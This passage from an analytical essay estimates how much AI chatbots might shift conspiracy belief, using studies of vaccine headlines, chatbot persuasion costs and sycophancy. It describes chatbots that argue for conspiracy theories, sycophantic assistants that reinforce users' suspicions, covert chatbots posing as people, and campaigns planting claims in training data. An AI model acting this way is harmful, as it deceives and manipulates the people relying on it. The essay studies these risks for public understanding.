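A weakly persuasive message can do more harm than a strongly persuasive one if it reaches far more people. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand showed this in a 2024 study of Facebook during the first three months of the COVID-19 vaccine rollout. They defined a post's impact as the number of people who saw it multiplied by how much it persuaded each of them.

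*Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen 2025) summarizes experiments with 18,725 people in total. Researchers showed participants headlines and measured whether their intention to get vaccinated changed. The headlines came from 130 stories, some of them known misinformation and others from mainstream news. A separate group rated the headlines on qualities such as plausibility and political slant. The only quality that reliably predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine damages people's health.

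The team then used more ratings and a language-processing program to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine links that had spread widely on Facebook, and combined each prediction with Facebook's count of the users who had seen the link. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false did the most damage per view but received only 0.3% of 2.7 billion views, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). Unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine reduced vaccination intentions among US users by an estimated 2.3 percentage points. That is 46 times the effect of the flagged links, which therefore reduced intentions by about 0.05 points.

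One headline from a respected newspaper, about a doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination, had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. The article said that nobody yet knew why he had died, but most people on Facebook probably read only the headline.

The study measured intentions to get vaccinated, not conspiracy belief, although some of the flagged posts were about conspiracies, such as microchips in the vaccine. The team also estimated that up to 3 million more Americans might have got vaccinated without the unflagged stories. That figure is much less certain than the 46-fold ratio, because it assumes that a headline in a survey has the same effect as one that people scroll past, and that people do what they tell researchers they will. If the surveys exaggerated every headline's effect by the same factor, the 3 million would be too high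 but the ratio wouldn't change.

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that this pattern is general. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely even tens of times as persuasive as an average one.

Like the claims of the chatbot limited to true statements, many of the damaging vaccine headlines were accurate, so a filter for false statements would have let them through. Scheffler (2024) quotes Allen on a similar story that comes closer to a conspiracy theory. The most popular story on Facebook before the 2020 election was about military ballots found in the trash, most of them votes for Trump. The headline didn't mention that there were nine ballots, seven of them for him.

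### What a persuaded voter costs

A campaign that wants to use a chatbot has to get people to talk to it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated how much that costs. They first ran a survey experiment on lower college fees for illegal immigrants. A chatbot and a three-minute video each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later.

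They then tried to recruit people for similar conversations in three ways, and compared the cost with that of YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip:

| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Estimated cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment for chatting | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid participants from a survey site | $2.39 | $48 |
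| YouTube video advertisement | $0.05 | $100 |

The chatbot's figure in the last column is the cost of a conversation divided by the lasting effect, $3.68 / 0.05, or about $74.

AI looks cheaper in this table only because the two calculations use different assumptions. Chen and his co-authors asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect in a survey would remain in the real world, where people don't have to pay attention. The median answer was 14%, and the lowest was 1%. Chen and his co-authors used 1% for the video but assumed the chatbot would keep 100% of its effect.

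If we use 14% for the video, its cost falls to about $7 per persuaded voter:

$0.05 / (0.05 × 0.14) ≈ $7

If we use 14% for the chatbot as well, its cost rises to between $340 and $530. That may overstate the cost, since someone typing replies is probably paying more attention than someone waiting for an advertisement to end. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, and their study doesn't establish that AI is the cheaper way to persuade voters.

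The study's recruitment figures are more useful. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, only 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If half of all American adults saw it and responded at that rate, there would be about 1.1 million conversations and, on the study's generous assumptions, 57,000 persuaded voters. The experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are more persuasive. A model twice as persuasive would halve the cost per persuaded voter, but it wouldn't make more people answer the advertisement.

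### A worked estimate

The same method can give a rough idea of what AI might do to conspiracy belief:

Average shift = reach × effect per exposure × persistence − whatever AI displaces or others counter

Here, reach is the share of adults who have a conversation in which AI promotes a particular conspiracy theory. For the effect per exposure, we can use the 13.7-point rise from the first experiment in which a chatbot argued for such theories. (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, give 13.6 in the latest version of their paper, which makes no real difference.) Nobody has measured how long an implanted conspiracy belief lasts, so the table tries two values. One is the 14% of AI's effect on policy opinions that remained five to ten months later, and the other is full persistence. (This 14% has nothing to do with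 the experts' 14%, which concerns the move from surveys to real life.)

| Reach | Average shift if 14% remains | Average shift if all of it remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 points | 0.14 points |
| 10% | 0.19 points | 1.4 points |
| 30% | 0.6 points | 4.1 points |

These numbers illustrate the arithmetic and aren't a forecast. They are points on a 0-to-100 scale, before subtracting anything. If people's answers were spread evenly over the scale, two polls of 2,000 people each would typically differ by about 0.9 points by chance. Pollsters would therefore probably notice the 4.1, but they could easily miss the 0.6 and couldn't detect the 0.02.

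Reach matters most in this calculation because we know least about it. In the experiments, the effect per exposure ranged from about 5 points for a model instructed to be truthful to 23 points for the most persuasive model, a fivefold range. The two values for persistence differ by a factor of seven. But reach could be 0.1% if only a few curious people find a chatbot that promotes the theory, or 30% if a popular assistant promotes it, a 300-fold range.

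However, the inputs are connected, so we can't combine the highest value of each. The 13.7-point effect required a conversation of several minutes about one theory, with a person who was already unsure about it. Only a minority of people are unsure about any given theory, and few of them will spend that long discussing it. AI could reach far more people with passing remarks, but the chatbot that slipped arguments about basic income into ordinary tasks had only about a tenth of the effect of a conversation devoted to the subject. An average shift of 4.1 points would need wide reach, a strong effect and no fading together, so it is closer to an upper limit than to a likely result.

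### The same average, different harm

An average change of 0.02 points could be harmless or not, depending on how it is distributed. If 1% of American adults, about 2.6 million people, had such a conversation, each might keep a seventh of the effect and end up about two points more inclined to believe the theory, which would hardly matter. Or one in seven might keep the whole effect while the rest went back to their old opinion.

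In the second case, some people would change a great deal. In the first conspiracy experiment, Costello and colleagues found that belief rose by at least 40 points for 7% of the people who heard the case for their theory. Of 2.6 million people, 7% is about 180,000. If one in seven of them kept the new belief, about 25,000 Americans would have gone from doubt to near conviction. This wouldn't show up in a national average, just as trials of feeds can't detect rare conversions.

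The real number could be much lower. Some of those 40-point jumps may be noise, since people don't always give the same answer twice, and the experiment had no neutral conversations for comparison. People who change their minds a lot may also be the quickest to change them back. But people do differ in how easily they are persuaded. Pooling all four experiments, Costello's team estimated that the gap between hearing the case for a theory and hearing the case against it was 17.5 points for the least persuadable quarter of participants and 39.1 for the most persuadable quarter. The people who trust AI most were easier to persuade, and they may also be the most likely to consult it about a suspicion.

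### What would people have done instead?

The last part of the formula could change the answer from harm to benefit. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that the effect of using a chatbot depends on what it replaces. He describes experiments in which people looked into US crime rates and vaccine safety with ChatGPT, with an ordinary internet search, or not at all. Those who used ChatGPT ended up with more accurate beliefs than those who had looked at nothing, but no more accurate than those who had searched. The experiments used older models, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

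Suppose a chatbot raises Marta's belief in the moon-landing hoax by 13.7 points. If she would otherwise have watched a hoax video that raised it by 5 points, the chatbot added only 8.7 points. If she would otherwise have asked her brother, who knows a lot about cameras, the chatbot added more than 13.7 points, because she also missed his correction.

Chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories could offset this harm. Suppose 1% of adults have a conversation that promotes a theory and another 1% have one that argues against it. If 14% of the increase in the first group's belief lasts, average belief among all adults rises by 0.02 points. If the second group's belief falls by 12.1 points and the full decrease lasts, as it roughly did for two months in the 2024 experiments, the average falls by 0.12 points. The net effect of AI would be to reduce average belief by 0.10 points.

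That result depends heavily on the two persistence figures, which come from different studies of different kinds of belief. If both effects faded equally, they would nearly cancel out. The average also combines people who had different conversations, so a drop in belief in one group wouldn't help those who became believers in the other.

The baseline also matters in law. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative AI that leads people to make a harmful decision "they would not have otherwise taken". But as far as Tappin can tell, neither the Act nor its guidelines specify what "otherwise" refers to. A company could appear to break the law if its AI is compared with no AI at all, but not if it is compared with the videos its users would have watched instead.

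How far these numbers apply depends on who is using the AI and why. A covert campaign, an assistant that agrees with its users, and an assistant whose owner steers its answers differ mainly in how many people they reach and whether those people chose the topic.

### A covert campaign

Suppose a foreign government uses chatbots that pose as ordinary people to convince Americans that their own officials planned a disease outbreak. The history of recommendation systems suggests that the campaign will struggle to find an audience beyond people who already like such theories. In 2016, posts by Russian trolls reached many millions of Americans but were a tiny part of what Americans saw.

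Recruiting people is probably a bigger obstacle than money. At Chen's price of $3.68 per conversation, talking to 1% of American adults would cost about $10 million, which many governments could afford. But if people responded at the rate they did to Chen's paid advertisement, the campaign would have to show its advertisement to more than 290 million people, and the country has only about 260 million adults. If the campaign did reach 1% of adults and its conversations were as persuasive as those in the experiment, average belief several months later would be 0.02 points higher.

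A campaign can also reach people without advertising, by having its accounts reply in comment threads or send messages. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites reports that political campaigns and covert operations already use AI for two-way text conversations with the public. It also notes that labelling a message as AI-generated has not been found to make it less persuasive, so recognizing that they are talking to a machine may not protect people. But platforms increasingly check who is behind an account, and people can easily ignore a stranger who wants to discuss a conspiracy theory for 14 minutes.

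Olejnik (2026), in *Weaponising AI*, expects much larger effects. He argues that political actors can now shape attitudes simply by generating large amounts of plausible, authoritative-sounding information. More text seems to help within a conversation, where AI's advantage over debaters came largely from the number of claims it could make. But this doesn't apply to the internet as a whole, where each additional article competes for readers. Volume might matter more in the first hours after an unexpected event, before journalists have published much, or in a language with few news outlets.

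A campaign could also try to plant its claims in the data that other people's chatbots draw on. The fact-checking network SEE Check quotes a researcher who says this isn't hard, because a claim that appears often enough in the data "will become a fact". If popular assistants then repeated the claim to people who asked about the outbreak, the campaign would reach an audience it could never have built itself.

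We can be fairly confident that a covert campaign working through its own accounts won't noticeably change average belief across a large country. We should be less confident about a close local election or a town where a rumour has already caused violence, since a few hundred people could matter there. We should expect more harm if platforms' records show that several percent of the people these accounts contact go on to have long conversations with them, and more still if tests show that leading assistants regularly repeat planted claims.

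### An assistant that agrees with its users

Users of a sycophantic assistant bring up conspiracy theories themselves. The closest comparison is YouTube, which recommended many more conspiracy videos to accounts that had already watched some, but few to accounts with other interests. If chatbots follow the same pattern, they will mostly strengthen suspicions people already have and create few new conspiracy theorists.

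The extra harm from chatbots depends especially on what they replace. The study that found AI models more approving of users' actions than people were compared the models mostly with strangers on Reddit or advice columnists. In its experiments on personal conflicts, the less agreeable chatbot was at one point instructed to treat the user's behaviour as morally unacceptable. Tappin points out that people might otherwise have confided in a friend or a spouse, who could be even more sycophantic than the AI.

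How much extra harm a chatbot does by encouraging a conspiracy theory depends on what the user would have done without it. A man who suspects a plot behind a vaccine might otherwise have joined a group whose members all agree with him, in which case a chatbot that half agrees could be a moderating influence. But if he would otherwise have kept the thought to himself and forgotten it, even mild encouragement is extra harm. We don't know which is more common.

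An invented example shows how this could look good on average and still be bad for many people. Suppose 2% of adults regularly discuss a theory with a chatbot that agrees with them, which keeps their belief 10 points higher than it would have been. Another 6% ask a chatbot that disagrees, and end up 5 points lower. The average changes by:

0.02 × 10 − 0.06 × 5 = −0.1

AI has reduced average belief slightly, but more than five million Americans now believe the theory more strongly. They are probably the people who already believed it most, because believers have the most reason to choose a chatbot that agrees with them.

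We can be moderately confident that few uninterested people will become believers. This prediction rests on audits and viewing records from a different technology, recommendation algorithms, but it also fits how chatbots respond when researchers ask them about well-known conspiracy theories. We can be much less certain about how far a chatbot might push someone who is already suspicious, because the experiments on agreeable chatbots involved short conversations about political issues or personal conflicts, not months of discussion about a suspected conspiracy.

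A better test would take people who already ask chatbots about conspiracy theories, randomly assign them a more or less agreeable version for several months, and measure their beliefs before and after. A third group would go without a chatbot, to show what people do instead. If the agreeable version raised belief well above the third group's level, and especially if it turned people with only a passing interest into committed believers, sycophancy would be a much bigger problem than the evidence from YouTube suggests.

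### An assistant steered by its owner

The most harm could come from a company, or a government with power over one, deliberately slanting the answers of an assistant that much of the population uses. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, so the owner of a popular one wouldn't need to recruit an audience. The chatbot wouldn't need to be very persuasive either, because a small effect on many people can do more harm in total than a large effect on a few, as with the vaccine headlines.

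In the basic income experiment, hidden arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations over eight weeks, or about one point on a 100-point scale if answers are spread evenly. If an assistant had the same effect on 30% of adults, average opinion would move by 0.3 points. A covert chatbot that moved 0.1% of adults by 13.7 points would move the average by 0.014 points, about a twentieth as much.

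Repetition could maintain the effect without making it very large. Suppose each month of slanted answers adds one point, and 40% of the accumulated effect survives from one month to the next. The shift would level off at:

1 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7 points

The effect would then fade within a few months if the owner stopped slanting the answers. If 90% of the effect remained from one month to the next, it would level off at 10 points. No experiment has followed people through months of slanted answers on a subject they chose to ask about, so we can't say which estimate is closer.

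The X experiment is the most relevant evidence on recommendation systems, because it shows that a platform's choices can change people's opinions. But the effect was modest and concerned political opinions. An owner promoting an outright conspiracy theory would be asking people to accept something much further from what they already think.

Users might notice that a chatbot is slanted and stop using it. In the basic income experiment, people rated the slanted chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. In Costello's first experiment, however, people rated the chatbot that promoted a conspiracy theory as about as unbiased as the one that argued against it. Trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people who heard the case for the theory, and by 0.37 among those who heard the case against it. The results may differ because people in Costello's experiment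 had chosen the subject, while the basic income chatbot kept bringing up a policy nobody had asked about. If so, a slant would be harder to notice and probably more persuasive if the chatbot's owner limited it to answers to relevant questions.

Safeguards offer little protection when the company that has to enforce them wants to mislead. Costello's team warns that if designers told their models to mislead, most would comply and probably succeed. Owners could also influence people without lying. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* points out that they can decide which positions their models will argue for. If both sides in a referendum relied on the same assistant and it argued well for only one of them, equal access wouldn't make the contest fair.

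An owner still faces other limits. Employees may talk to journalists, researchers can ask the assistant the same questions every week, and people can compare its answers with a rival's. These limits are much weaker in a country where the state controls both the assistants and the press. The evidence on recommendation systems comes mostly from democracies with many competing news sources, so we can't learn much from it about such a country.

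This forecast is therefore the least certain of the three. Even with a very large audience, a small shift in average belief seems more likely than mass conversion, but a shift of a point or two across a whole country would still be more than any covert campaign is likely to achieve. If one assistant's answers changed abruptly, researchers could run a good test by surveying its users and its rivals' users before and after the change to see whether their beliefs diverged. If the gap widened by several points and lasted for months, we should expect much more harm from AI persuasion than the history of recommendation algorithms suggests.
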